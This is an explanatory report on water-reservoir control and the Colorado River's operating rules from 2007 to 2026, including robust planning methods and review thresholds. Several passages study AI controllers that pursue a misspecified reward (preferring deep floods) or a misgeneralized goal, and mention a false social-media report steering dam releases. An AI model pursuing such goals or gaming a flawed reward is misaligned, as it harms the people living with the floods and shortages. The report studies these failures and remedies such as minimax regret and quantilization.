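Testing a controller over thousands of flow sequences can reveal distribution shift, because its score will fall on the sequences it can't handle. It won't reveal a misspecified objective if the test uses the training reward. The controller that prefers deep floods would score well no matter how many storms were tested. Testers need to measure things outside the reward, such as flood depth, and show the resulting floods and shortages to the people who would live with them.

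### Planning for the worst model

Three technical remedies address parts of this problem. A robust Markov decision process deals with uncertainty about how the system behaves. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robust version replaces those probabilities with a set of possible ones and plans for the least favourable:

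V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }

V(s) is the value of state s, and P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the designers consider plausible after action a.

For the reservoir with two seasons left to plan for, let d be the chance of a dry interval. Releasing both units of water is worth 28 − 14d, and keeping one back is worth 24 − 4d. Suppose the designers think d lies between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.6, releasing both is worth 19.6 and keeping one is worth 21.6, so the robust policy keeps one. It gives up 2 units of value if d is actually 0.2. If the designers narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.35, the robust policy would release both.

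The method assumes that the set includes the true river, so it matters how designers build the set. InFlow, the hydropower study in the previous section, gave more weight to bad outcomes that already had some probability in its model. That approach can't include an outcome with a probability of zero, and the Bureau of Reclamation's 2007 simulations gave a zero probability to a decade as dry as 2012 to 2021.

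*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) defines the set with the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Such a set can include distributions with flows slightly lower than any in the record.

The formula also lets the worst case change independently at every step, though a single error, such as an overestimate of average flow, would probably affect every year in the same way. Treating the steps as independent makes the calculation manageable, but the added pessimism can lead the controller to hold back more water than the evidence justifies.

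### Training on the futures that hurt most

A controller can learn the wrong rule even when its reward is right. Suppose that during training the lake was low every late summer, and only then. "Save water in late summer" and "save water when the lake is low" would lead to the same releases, so the controller could learn either. If it learned the first, it would fail to save water in a winter drought. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization when the controller still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

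Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Standard training maximises average reward over the training futures. If winter droughts appear in 1 per cent of them and the wrong lesson costs the district $40 million each time, the average loss is only $0.4 million. Training that stops within $1 million of the best average could leave the mistake uncorrected.

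Minimax-regret training searches for the futures where the controller falls furthest short of the best achievable result and trains the controller on them. The $40 million then counts in full, however rare the drought. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training for average performance, but not approximate training for minimax regret. In simulated grid worlds, regret-based training methods were also less prone to goal misgeneralization, though they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

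The results from California's high-regret futures support the same conclusion, although Cohen and colleagues averaged over those futures and didn't use minimax regret. The approach works only if the training program can generate the future that exposes the mistake and reasonably estimate the best achievable result there. It also assumes that the reward is correct, so a controller trained this way on the Gym4ReaL reward would more reliably learn to prefer deep floods.

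### Limiting the search for high scores

Jessica Taylor (not the Taylor of the reservoir studies) proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016) to address the misspecified reward. The system starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the yearly release plans that experienced operators would choose. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the action with the highest score.

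With q at 0.05, the system chooses among the best-scoring twentieth of the operators' plans. This makes any one plan at most 20 times as likely as it was under the operators. For any harm c that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

The bound holds even if nobody has thought of the harm or included it in the reward. If the operators would choose a plan with some serious unlisted harm once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer will choose one at most once in 500. A system that maximised the flawed reward might choose such a plan every time. (The optimizer's curse is weaker too, since the system no longer seeks out the single highest estimate.)

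A smaller q gives a higher expected score but a weaker guarantee, and the guarantee weakens further with each separate choice. With q at 0.05, two successive choices could make a harmful pair of actions up to 400 times as likely, and twelve monthly choices would make the bound useless. The system should therefore quantilize over whole plans, although these are harder to generate and rank.

Above all, the guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe in current conditions. Operators who learned their habits in wetter decades might empty a reservoir in a drought, and a quantilizer would inherit those habits. It could protect people if the reward omitted something important, but not if the river changed. A robust Markov decision process can allow for changes in the river but is still vulnerable to omissions in the reward. A designer could combine the two methods by ranking the operators'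 plans by worst-case score, but would still have to justify the set of models and the choice of operators.

### Language models as planners and water users

Language models can work with information that a conventional controller can't read. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) simulates a network in which each reservoir has its own learned controller. A language model reads weather forecasts, regulations and news, and adjusts how strongly the controllers coordinate with their neighbours. Fu and colleagues report 23 per cent better handling of uncertainty and a 68 per cent faster response to floods, on measures they defined themselves.

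Their reward shows how easy it is to leave something out. It scores ecological flow by adding up the releases from all the reservoirs and comparing the total with a single requirement, so in that term a large release at one dam can make up for a dry riverbed below another. The system also takes in social media alerts, so a false report of a chemical spill could influence how much water the dams release.

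Other researchers use language models to generate possible futures for people to consider. In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (August 2026), Zeng, Voinov and colleagues applied such a system to the Netherlands' nitrogen crisis, in which emissions from farming damage nature reserves and groundwater. The system researched the background and created five agents to represent interested parties, including a farmers' union, an environmental organisation and the agriculture minister. Three expert agents then worked out the social, environmental and economic effects of the minister's decisions.

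The agents worked through three five-year rounds, from 2026 to 2041. At the end of each round, the system proposed two scenarios and continued with one. In the main run, farmers at first sabotaged the monitoring equipment, then accepted a deal that tied financial support to restoring the equipment. The researchers also went back and followed an alternative in which the deal collapsed and the European Union imposed heavy fines.

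Zeng and colleagues had a different language model evaluate the results. It rated most aspects as strong but found a gap in the story, because the minister kept enacting policies alone despite a legislative deadlock. It also warned against treating a coherent story as a reliable prediction. Both runs ended in stability by 2041 only because of the scenarios that the system or the researchers selected, and the unexplored scenarios included a total collapse of governance.

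A language model could help with the first step of robust decision making by suggesting futures that planners had overlooked. The evaluation doesn't establish that a language model can pick a good policy, because it judged the quality of the scenarios and had no outcomes to compare them with. Pei and colleagues also recommend using language models as decision aids instead of stand-alone planners, because the models' reasoning over long plans wasn't reliable enough.

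Agents that act for different water users raise a separate problem, because each can serve its own user's interests and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose ten farms share an aquifer, and each has an agent that tries to maximise that farm's income. Pumping an extra unit earns a farm $3,000 but lowers the water table, which costs each of the ten farms $500. A farm therefore gains $2,500 by pumping the extra unit, whatever the others do. If all ten pump it, each farm earns $3,000 but loses $5,000. Each agent has chosen correctly given its goal, so making the agents more capable wouldn't help unless they could also reach and enforce an agreement.

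A water district might decide to run a single allocation system for all ten farms. That would remove the race to pump, but one error could affect every farm at once, and someone would still have to decide how the system weighs the farms against each other.

### Whether capable models will notice their own failures

An optimist could argue that only narrow controllers have these problems. A more capable system might detect that the river no longer behaves as its simulator predicts, or that a metre of floodwater is worse than a centimetre, and request help. The two cases need different kinds of evidence.

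There is some support for the first. The system for Oroville learned when to replace its release rule, and it worked in projections outside its training set. In *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, a simulated planner for Manhattan's flood defences adjusts its strategy as it observes sea level rise. However, both systems monitor changes their designers expected, such as higher demand or higher sea levels.

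Detecting a change in conditions also takes data, which a more capable model can't create. If a river's yearly flow typically varies by 30 per cent around its average, it takes about 36 years of data for a 10 per cent fall in that average to equal two standard errors. A model that included the causes could detect the fall sooner, for example by linking lower flow to higher temperatures. Scientists had made this link for the Colorado River before 2007, but the Bureau of Reclamation still couldn't turn their conclusion into numbers for its simulations.

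Language models have an advantage in the second case because their training text covers much of what people care about. The evaluator in the nitrogen study pointed out scenario weaknesses that its instructions didn't list as faults. But it was reviewing another model's work, which is easier than finding fault with a plan while carrying it out.

Older research gives mixed evidence on whether models can judge what they know. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When the models had to predict which questions they could answer, their confidence was less well calibrated on new kinds of task, which is the situation that matters for a controller in unfamiliar conditions. Models have improved greatly since then, and Zeng and colleagues cite their success with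 open mathematical problems. But mathematicians can check a proof soon after a model produces it, whereas a bad water-release policy may look fine until the next long drought.

A direct test would change a simulated river without notifying the controller. Testers could also leave a quantity such as flood depth out of the reward, and record whether the system flagged the problem before any damage occurred. They would have to count false alarms too, because a controller that hands decisions back every dry month would save its operators little work.

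## How the Colorado River's fixed thresholds performed, 2007 to 2026

The Colorado River offers a test outside the simulator because a simple written rule governed two reservoirs there for 19 years. Under guidelines adopted in 2007, the projected levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell determined how much water the Bureau of Reclamation released and how much it cut deliveries. People made the projections and signed the orders, but the guidelines mostly fixed the responses in advance, and a program could have carried them out.

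### The Compact's threshold

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 set the river's oldest threshold. It gave each half of the basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year, and the Upper Division states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) promised not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry, just below the present Glen Canyon Dam, to drop below a total of 75 maf over any ten consecutive years. A ten-year total lets wet years make up for dry ones, but it does not adjust if the river shrinks permanently.

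The states disagree about what the promise requires. *Statement from JB Hamby, Colorado River Commissioner for California* puts the duty at an average of 8.25 million acre-feet a year for the Lower Basin and Mexico together, however little water the river produces. Upper Basin officials point to the word "cause" and argue that a warming climate, not their water use, is depleting the river.

The table shows how much water would be left for the Upper Basin at each flow. The first two flows come from The Water Desk's *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds over Colorado River*, and the third comes from the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026*, a collection of papers by academics and former water officials.

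| Average natural flow (maf a year) | Left after delivering 7.5 | Left after delivering 8.25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14.7 (historical average) | 7.2 | 6.45 |
| 11.2 (2020–2024) | 3.7 | 2.95 |
| 10.3 (latest seven years) | 2.8 | 2.05 |

If the river's flow falls by 30 per cent, the water left for the Upper Basin falls by more than 60 per cent. The Upper Basin uses roughly 4 million acre-feet a year, so at recent flows it cannot meet either figure for long without using less. So far, water stored in Lake Powell has covered the difference.

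Changing the Compact would take the consent of all seven state legislatures and Congress. The Lower Basin states benefit from a fixed delivery and have little reason to give it up. The Compact also doesn't specify what should happen if the ten-year total falls below the threshold.

### The elevation bands of 2007

The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) explains that the older operating criteria had no objective rules for low reservoirs, which became a problem as levels fell after 2000. The 2007 guidelines were more specific. Each August, the Bureau of Reclamation projected the lakes' levels for 1 January and used a schedule to determine the coming year's operations from those projections.

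The schedule set Lake Powell's yearly release based on the lake's elevation. When Lake Powell was very high, the agency sent extra water downstream to even out Lake Powell and Lake Mead. In the next band down, the release was normally 8.23 maf. Between 3,525 and 3,575 feet, it was 7.48 maf, or 8.23 maf if Lake Mead was expected to be below 1,025 feet. Below 3,525 feet, the agency balanced the two lakes' contents by releasing between 7.0 and 9.5 maf.

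At Lake Mead, the schedule set the cuts to Lower Basin deliveries. A drought plan added larger ones in 2019.

| Projected level of Lake Mead (feet) | Cut under the 2007 rules (acre-feet a year) | Cut with the 2019 plan added |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,075–1,090 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 1,050–1,075 | 333,000 | 533,000 |
| 1,045–1,050 | 417,000 | 617,000 |
| 1,025–1,045 | 417,000 | 867,000 to 1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 |

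Arizona and Nevada bore all of the 2007 cuts, and Arizona took most of them. California, which has older rights, faced no cuts until the 2019 plan, and then only if Lake Mead fell below 1,045 feet. Even the largest 2007 cut was less than 7 per cent of the Lower Basin's normal 7.5 million acre-feet.

The 2007 guidelines relied on automatic responses to a moderate shortage and on negotiation in a severe one. The schedule had no larger cut if Lake Mead kept falling below 1,025 feet. Instead, the Secretary of the Interior had to consult the states each year about whether the lake might drop below 1,000 feet and, if so, what else to do. The guidelines also required a formal review to begin by the end of 2020 and were due to expire in 2026.

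### Amendments and emergency measures

The states began adding to the rules well before the first shortage. A 2014 agreement set up voluntary pilot measures in the Lower Basin. The 2019 plan added the larger cuts and required consultation if Lake Mead was expected to fall to 1,030 feet or below within two years, with the aim of keeping it above 1,020 feet. In the Upper Basin, the plan provided for releases from reservoirs further upstream to keep Lake Powell above 3,525 feet.

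The new consultation clause took effect in 2021, the year of the first shortage declaration. The Lower Basin states responded with a plan to leave another 500,000 acre-feet a year in Lake Mead. In June 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation asked the seven states for 2 to 4 million acre-feet of further cuts, but they couldn't agree on how to make them.

Meanwhile, the agency had begun to depart from the schedule so that Lake Powell would stay above 3,490 feet and it would not have to rely on Glen Canyon Dam's lower outlets. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) describes one emergency operation in which the agency planned to release 500,000 acre-feet from upstream reservoirs and hold back 480,000 acre-feet that it would otherwise have released to Lake Mead.

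A 2024 supplement added this kind of reduction to the guidelines, allowing the agency to cut Lake Powell's yearly release to as little as 6.0 maf to keep the lake above 3,500 feet. The Lower Basin states also agreed to conserve 3 maf by the end of 2026, with federal payments for most of it.

The August projections continued to set the mandatory cuts. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lake Mead’s water woes deepen* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Nevada would lose 7 per cent of its share in 2026, its fifth year of cuts in a row. It also reported a projection that Lake Mead would probably reach a record low by June 2027, but the lake reached one ten months before then.

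### The collapse of 2026

The basin's snowpack in the winter of 2025–26 was the lowest since records began in the 1930s, and it followed two years of low flow. At one point, federal forecasters projected that Lake Powell would reach 3,490 feet in December 2026 and 3,476 feet the following March, according to the Water Resources Research Center's *Glen Canyon Dam, Colorado River*.

In the spring the government cut Lake Powell's release for the year by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6.0 million, and decided to send between 660,000 and 1 million acre-feet down from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. These measures protected Lake Powell partly at Lake Mead's expense. The agency had set the Lower Basin's mandatory cut for 2026 the previous August, based on a once-a-year check of the lake, so the cut stayed at 533,000 acre-feet even though the inflow had changed.

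The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* notes that Lake Powell and Lake Mead both reached record lows in August. Together they held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than half of what Lake Mead alone can hold. Yet in 19 years the official cuts had never gone beyond those for the 1,045–1,050 foot band, so the larger cuts intended for an emergency never took effect.

The seven states had still not agreed on new rules, although the Secretary of the Interior had brought their governors together several times. The 2007 agreement had taken less than three years to negotiate, and the new talks had already lasted longer (CalMatters, 2026). The government released its own decision on 21 August, and new operations were due to begin on 1 October.

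### A framework with two-year rules

The decision adopted the ten-year framework proposed in July, and the first operating rules under it cover 2027 and 2028. The framework's main limits are:

- Lower Basin cuts of up to 3.0 maf a year.
- Yearly releases from Lake Powell of between 5.0 and 12.0 maf.
- Voluntary contributions from the Upper Basin of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year.

The second year of each two-year cycle begins in October with a review of the current rules, whether or not either lake has crossed a threshold. Draft rules follow in March, the states have until 1 May to submit any joint proposal, and the Secretary issues the final version by 1 August. If the states reach a long-term agreement, the Secretary can replace the framework or adopt rules that last longer than two years.

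The table lists the main rules for 2027 and 2028. Each response in the middle column either follows from a projection or applies every year. For those in the right column, the government must consult the states, tribes and others before deciding what to do.

| Situation | Automatic response | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Powell expected at 3,565 feet or higher on 1 October | Release 8.23, 8.0 or 7.5 maf, whichever is the first to keep the lake at 3,510 feet | None |
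| Lake Powell expected between 3,540 and 3,565 feet | Release 8.0, 7.5 or 7.0 maf, by the same test | None |
| Lake Powell expected below 3,540 feet | Start at 7.0 maf if that keeps the lake above 3,510 feet; otherwise wait until April to choose between 6.0 and 7.0 maf | Required if holding 3,500 feet would take over 2.0 maf, or if a state objects to how the burden is shared |
| Lake Powell later projected below 3,510 feet | Cut the release to as little as 6.0 maf, with help from upstream reservoirs | None |
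| Lake Powell projected below 3,500 feet | None beyond the cut to 6.0 maf | Required; the release may then fall to 5.0 maf |
| Lake Mead in both years, at any level | Cut Lower Basin supply by 1.25 maf, to 6.25 maf | None |
| Lake Mead projected below 1,010 feet within 12 months | None beyond the 1.25 maf cut | Required, to consider further action |
| Lake Mead likely to reach 1,125 feet | None | Required, to consider a larger supply |

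At Lake Powell, the new rules keep elevation bands but choose each release by checking whether the lake would stay high enough. They also allow monthly adjustments from October to April, so the agency no longer has to wait a year to correct a poor projection. At Lake Mead, the rules drop the bands and keep the cut the same however far the lake falls, unless consultation leads to an increase. The ten-year framework sets the elevation for that consultation at 1,000 feet, and the rules for 2027 and 2028 raise it to 1,010 feet.

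The planned split of the cut is 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. This split depends on an agreement among the three states. Without one, the Secretary divides the same total according to existing law.

The automatic rules may soon reach their limits. On 12 October 2026, Lake Powell stood at 3,519 feet, only nine feet above the minimum the agency has promised to maintain (Thompson 2026, *Colorado River Experts*). The Utton Center's *Colorado River Basin Storage Continues Slide Toward System Crash* had already warned that another year as dry as 2025 would probably use up most of the reasonably accessible water in the two lakes.

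### Why the lakes kept falling

People have blamed the decline on a drier river, cuts that were too small, thresholds that were too low, and politics. Of these, the drop in the river's flow involves the most water. The Research Group puts the river's flow over the latest seven years at 32 per cent below the twentieth-century average, a loss of nearly 5 maf a year. The largest cut in the 2019 plan was 1.1 maf.

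But the drought cannot fully explain the decline, because the Lower Basin was using more than its supply even in ordinary years. The decision framework estimates losses to evaporation and other causes at and below Lake Mead at about 1.3 maf a year, and tributaries between the two dams add roughly 0.8 maf. These figures give a simple yearly balance for Lake Mead, in maf:

| Case | Release from Lake Powell | Deliveries, including 1.5 to Mexico | Yearly loss of storage |
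|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cuts | 8.23 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Largest 2007 cut | 8.23 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest 2019 cut | 8.23 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| 2027 rules, higher release | 7.0 | 7.75 | 1.3 |
| 2027 rules, lowest automatic release | 6.0 | 7.75 | 2.3 |

The balance leaves out voluntary conservation and Mexico's own reductions, and a smaller lake would lose less to evaporation. It still shows that the 2007 cuts couldn't have stabilised Lake Mead, even with a normal release from Lake Powell. The largest 2019 cut, which applied only below 1,025 feet, would nearly have done so. The 2027 cut is larger, but the release from Lake Powell is now so much lower that Lake Mead will probably keep falling.

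Starting small cuts earlier would have helped much less than making larger ones. If the 2007 rules had imposed their smallest cut from 2008, instead of waiting for the first shortage year in 2022, they would have saved at most 4.7 maf over those 14 years. A cut of 1.1 maf every year from 2008 to 2026 would have saved up to 18 maf more than the actual mandatory cuts, which is more than both lakes held in August 2026. These figures are upper limits, because some of the water would have evaporated and some users would have conserved less voluntarily.

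A run of wet years might have hidden the problem for longer, but the Utton Center estimates that even a very wet year, like 2023, would provide only about two years of cushion unless people also used less water. Gardner (2026) also lists overallocation as a cause, alongside reduced snowpack and higher evaporation, in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*. In *Colorado River water conservation efforts get only halfway to a solution* (2026), Sarah Porter, a water policy researcher at Arizona State University, argues that conservation has solved only part of the problem.

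The cuts were so small partly for political reasons. The 2007 schedule contained what the states could accept, and they failed to agree when the Bureau of Reclamation asked for much more in 2022. Lower Basin states want mandatory cuts in both halves of the basin. Upper Basin states reply that their duty to send water downstream already limits their use, according to News From The States. CU Boulder Today's *'Like driving off a cliff at 2 mph'* (2026) says the resulting impasse has lasted for years.

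The river supplied less water, the rules cut demand too little, and the states could not agree on larger cuts in time. The Department of the Interior concluded in August that the 2007 guidelines had not been "robust enough", even with nearly continuous drought measures over the past decade.

### Nevada goes to court

Nevada sued three days after the government released its decision. The state's announcement, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations* (Galang, 2026), says Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet a year, leaving less than 86,500. It used nearly 212,500 acre-feet in 2024. The state complains that the Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts and that the government never analysed the effect on southern Nevada's $180 billion economy.

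The planned rules for 2027 and 2028 would cut Nevada's supply by only 50,000 acre-feet, leaving it more water than it used in 2024. Nevada's larger figure is what it could lose in a severe shortage, and the framework allows Lower Basin cuts to grow to 3.0 million acre-feet. The government can say that it has not chosen such a cut and would consult the states first, but a city planning a treatment plant or new housing has to consider what the rules would permit in six years as well as the cuts planned for the next two.

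Western Water's *Nevada takes Colorado River fight to federal court* (2026) describes Nevada's complaint, which makes six claims, including that the review left out important alternatives. Nevada wants the court to throw out both the decision and the operating rules.

Arizona asked on 16 October to join Nevada's lawsuit challenging the federal Colorado River plan (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). It argues that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). Later that month, the Interior Secretary warned the state over the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Interior secretary warns Arizona over Colorado River lawsuit*). By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond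 to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

The Research Group's December report is harsher about the system as a whole. The group's chair, Doug Kenney, writes that the governance framework for adapting to change "has collapsed" and that judges are taking over from negotiators. He adds that a few wet storms won't solve the basin's problems and that the arithmetic behind the states' legal shares no longer works.

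Another chapter calls for a serious study of options that include partly or completely draining Lake Powell and making Lake Mead the main reservoir. *Experts call for draining major reservoirs as Colorado River crisis deepens* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lowering Lake Powell could shrink its surface from about 60,000 acres to under 19,000, which would reduce evaporation there but increase it at Lake Mead. John Fleck, who co-wrote the chapter, says he and his colleagues want better technical information and aren't advocating a particular solution.

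The chapter also considers repairing Glen Canyon Dam so that it can release water safely at lower levels. Better outlets could make a threshold below 3,500 feet acceptable, although the dam would still lose its hydropower. Under the current rules, the dam's design stays fixed and water users have to adjust to it.

### The case for the old rules

The fixed rules also helped water users plan. Each August, they learned what they would lose the following year, so cities and farms could prepare for a 7 per cent cut. The 2007 agreement lasted nearly two decades, and CalMatters reports criticism that the new two-year rules will leave states guessing.

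The Department of the Interior credits the agreements made since 2000 with letting the system run by negotiation rather than court rulings. But in 2026, Nevada sued almost as soon as the government replaced the agreed schedule with its own framework. Castle, a legal scholar and former senior Interior official quoted in KUER's *‘Everybody loses’ if Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), considers it very risky to leave important questions about the river to nine judges who know little about it. Porter told the Boulder City Review that both sides face a risk in court because the outcome depends on how judges read the statutes.

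The fixed thresholds themselves may not have been what prevented lawsuits. The 2007 cuts took at most 20,000 acre-feet a year from Nevada, too little to justify suing. The states had also agreed to them, whereas the government imposed the 2026 framework without an agreement. A fixed schedule with cuts of 3.0 million acre-feet might have led to lawsuits too. The old rules made each year's cut predictable partly by drawing down the reservoirs to cover most of the shortage.

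The Compact's threshold may be the next source of conflict. In September, Neubecker (2026) warned in *What if?* that the river might cross a Compact "tripwire" in October. Lake Powell released roughly 80 maf in the ten years to September 2026, and small inflows below the dam added perhaps another 1 maf. The total is below the 82.5 maf that California's reading of the Compact requires, but above 75 maf.

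In the ten-year total, 2027 and 2028 will replace 2017 and 2018, when Lake Powell released about 9 maf each year. If the agency releases 7.0 maf in each of the new years, the total will fall to about 76 or 77 maf. At 6.0 maf a year, it would fall to about 74 or 75. The rule that protects Glen Canyon Dam could therefore push the total below the Compact's threshold by September 2028. The Lower Basin states could then make a "compact call", a demand that the Upper Basin use less so that more water flows downstream. No state has ever made one, and the states have not agreed on how it would work.

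## When a threshold should reopen the rule

An action threshold triggers a response that people set in advance, while a review threshold requires them to reconsider the rule itself. The same number can serve as both. When storage falls below a stated level, for example, the water district's software could cut every delivery by a tenth and notify the board that the release rule is due for review. For each threshold, the district has to decide whether crossing it should trigger the planned response, a review of the rule, or both.

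### The case for acting automatically

An automatic response is fast because nobody has to call a meeting. In the Colorado River guidelines for 2027 and 2028, the Department of the Interior specifies that the monthly adjustments to Lake Powell's release don't reopen the yearly consultation on operations. Reopening it would take up much of the time the adjustments are meant to save.

Water users can also plan around a response they know in advance. A farmer who knows that a lake level of 50 feet means a 10 per cent cut can decide in the autumn how much land to plant.

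Automatic responses are also harder to lobby against. Suppose a cut would save ten towns $1 million each and cost one farm district $6 million. The cut is worth making, but the district has six times as much reason to fight it as any single town has to defend it. If the parties agree on the cut years ahead, when nobody knows how dry the river will be or how soon it will apply, the district has less to gain from delay.

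These advantages depend on the response being the right size. The Colorado River cuts set in 2007 took effect as written but were too small to stop Lake Mead from falling. If a rule is based on wrong assumptions about the river, applying it promptly every year repeats the error.

### How much a crossing proves

A crossing can be evidence that the model behind the rule is wrong. Suppose the district's engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the river has permanently become drier. Storage then falls below a level that it had a 5 per cent chance of crossing if the river hadn't changed and a 40 per cent chance of crossing if it had. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the river has changed is now

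(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.085 ≈ 47%

Of 1,000 rivers like this one, 100 would have changed, and 40 of those would cross the threshold. Of the 900 unchanged rivers, 45 would also cross it. The crossing is therefore still slightly more likely to be bad luck than a sign of change, but it makes change almost five times as likely as before.

Whether 47 per cent is enough depends on what the district would do in response. Say a review costs $4 million and leads to a better rule, worth $20 million, if the river has changed. The review is worth its cost once the chance of change passes 20 per cent. Adopting a permanently drier rule without a review would also gain $20 million if the river has changed, but would lose $30 million if it hasn't, so it makes sense only above 60 per cent. At 47 per cent, the district should review the rule but not yet replace it.

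Suppose storage crosses a threshold in most ordinary dry spells, with a 30 per cent chance of a crossing if the river is unchanged and 45 per cent if it has changed. A crossing then raises the probability that the river has changed only from 10 to 14 per cent, which isn't enough to justify the review. The planned cut is the right response because the rule was written for such crossings. A threshold is a better trigger for review when a crossing is unlikely under the rule's own model but not under a plausible rival model.

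By this test, the decade from 2012 to 2021 was a reason to reopen the Colorado River's rules regardless of lake levels, because none of the 100 simulations behind those rules contained a decade that dry. The rules had no threshold based on the river's flow. They required a formal review to begin by the end of 2020, but that deadline was fixed in advance.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. An engineer who began at 2 per cent would reach 14 per cent after the first crossing and see no need for a review, while one who began at 30 per cent would reach 77 per cent. The two don't have to resolve this difference if the district has already agreed which crossings lead to a review. A second low year is not independent evidence, because a reservoir that ends one year low usually starts the next one low. Yearly inflow is a better measure here because less of it carries over from one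 year to the next.

### Setting the trigger early enough

A trigger has to leave time for the remedy. If storage falls by a steady amount each year, the latest safe trigger is

trigger level = failure level + yearly fall × years the remedy takes

Suppose a reservoir holds 12 million acre-feet (maf), supply fails at 4 maf, and a remedy such as a new pipeline takes four years. If planners expect a fall of 0.8 maf a year, they will set the trigger at 4 + 0.8 × 4, or 7.2 maf. If the fall is really 1.5 maf a year, that trigger leaves too little time:

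| Trigger | Years until failure at 0.8 maf a year | Years until failure at 1.5 maf a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7.2 maf | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 maf | 7.5 | 4.0 |

With the lower trigger and the faster fall, the pipeline opens nearly two years after supply fails. A trigger at 10 maf prevents this, but if the fall turns out to be 0.8 maf a year, the district will act 3.5 years earlier than it needs to.

If each year of failure costs $100 million and each year of owning an unneeded pipeline costs $10 million, the higher trigger is worth having once the chance of the faster fall exceeds about 16 per cent. Choosing a trigger therefore still involves the dispute over probabilities, though in a narrower form.

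The district could try to avoid the choice by continually measuring how fast storage is falling and adjusting the trigger to match. But the formula multiplies any error in the measured rate by four. If the yearly change in storage typically varies by 1.5 maf around its trend, a five-year average has a standard error of about 0.67 maf a year. An error of that size would move the trigger by about 2.7 maf, almost the whole gap between 7.2 and 10 maf.

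Shortening the remedy helps more. Suppose two of the four years go to design and permits, which are cheap, and two to construction, which is expensive. The district can start a review and the design work at 10 maf. If storage is falling by 1.5 maf a year, the design will be ready at 7 maf, just in time to start construction. If storage is falling by 0.8 maf a year, construction can wait until it reaches 5.6 maf. Setting one threshold for review and design and a lower one for construction gives the district most of the safety of the higher trigger while risking only the cost of early design work.

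### False alarms and missed changes

Real storage and inflow don't fall steadily, so a trigger can go off when nothing has changed or fail to go off when something has. Suppose a river's yearly inflow varies by 30 per cent around its average, independently from year to year, and the trigger is meant to detect a 20 per cent fall in that average. The table gives the chance of each error at a single check.

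| Review if average inflow is below | False alarm, 10 years of data | Missed change, 10 years | False alarm, 20 years | Missed change, 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% of normal | 30% | 6% | 23% | 1% |
| 90% of normal | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| 85% of normal | 6% | 30% | 1% | 23% |

Moving the trigger reduces false alarms only by increasing missed changes, or the reverse. More data reduces both, but the district has to wait another ten years for it. If the chance of change is 10 per cent, a false alarm costs $5 million and a missed change costs $50 million, then with ten years of data the middle trigger has the lowest expected cost, about $1.4 million.

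Frequent checking increases the number of false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. Checks on overlapping ten-year averages are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

*Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) made the same kind of calculation for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and the IJsselmeer. In the paper's plan, the Dutch government would decide around 2050 whether to leave the renovated dam as it is, raise it, or remove part of its outer mass and add natural features. It would raise the dam if the yearly chance of failure had grown to 1 in 5,000, and choose the natural design if the chance had dropped to 1 in 12,000. Faster sea-level rise or stronger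 storm surges could raise the risk.

Raso and colleagues first tried watching the rate of sea-level rise, averaged over ten years. This detected a faster rise with very little error, but it could barely distinguish stronger storms from no change. Watching the highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, worked for both. The combined expected cost of false alarms and missed changes was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which danger was growing.

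The yearly maximum didn't work for the other decision, because no trigger based on it could reliably detect a drop in risk to 1 in 12,000, which is close to the required standard of 1 in 10,000. Adding records from four neighbouring stations made the signal clearer but left a noticeable chance of error. The calculation also treated the stations as independent, but one storm can raise the water at all of them, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

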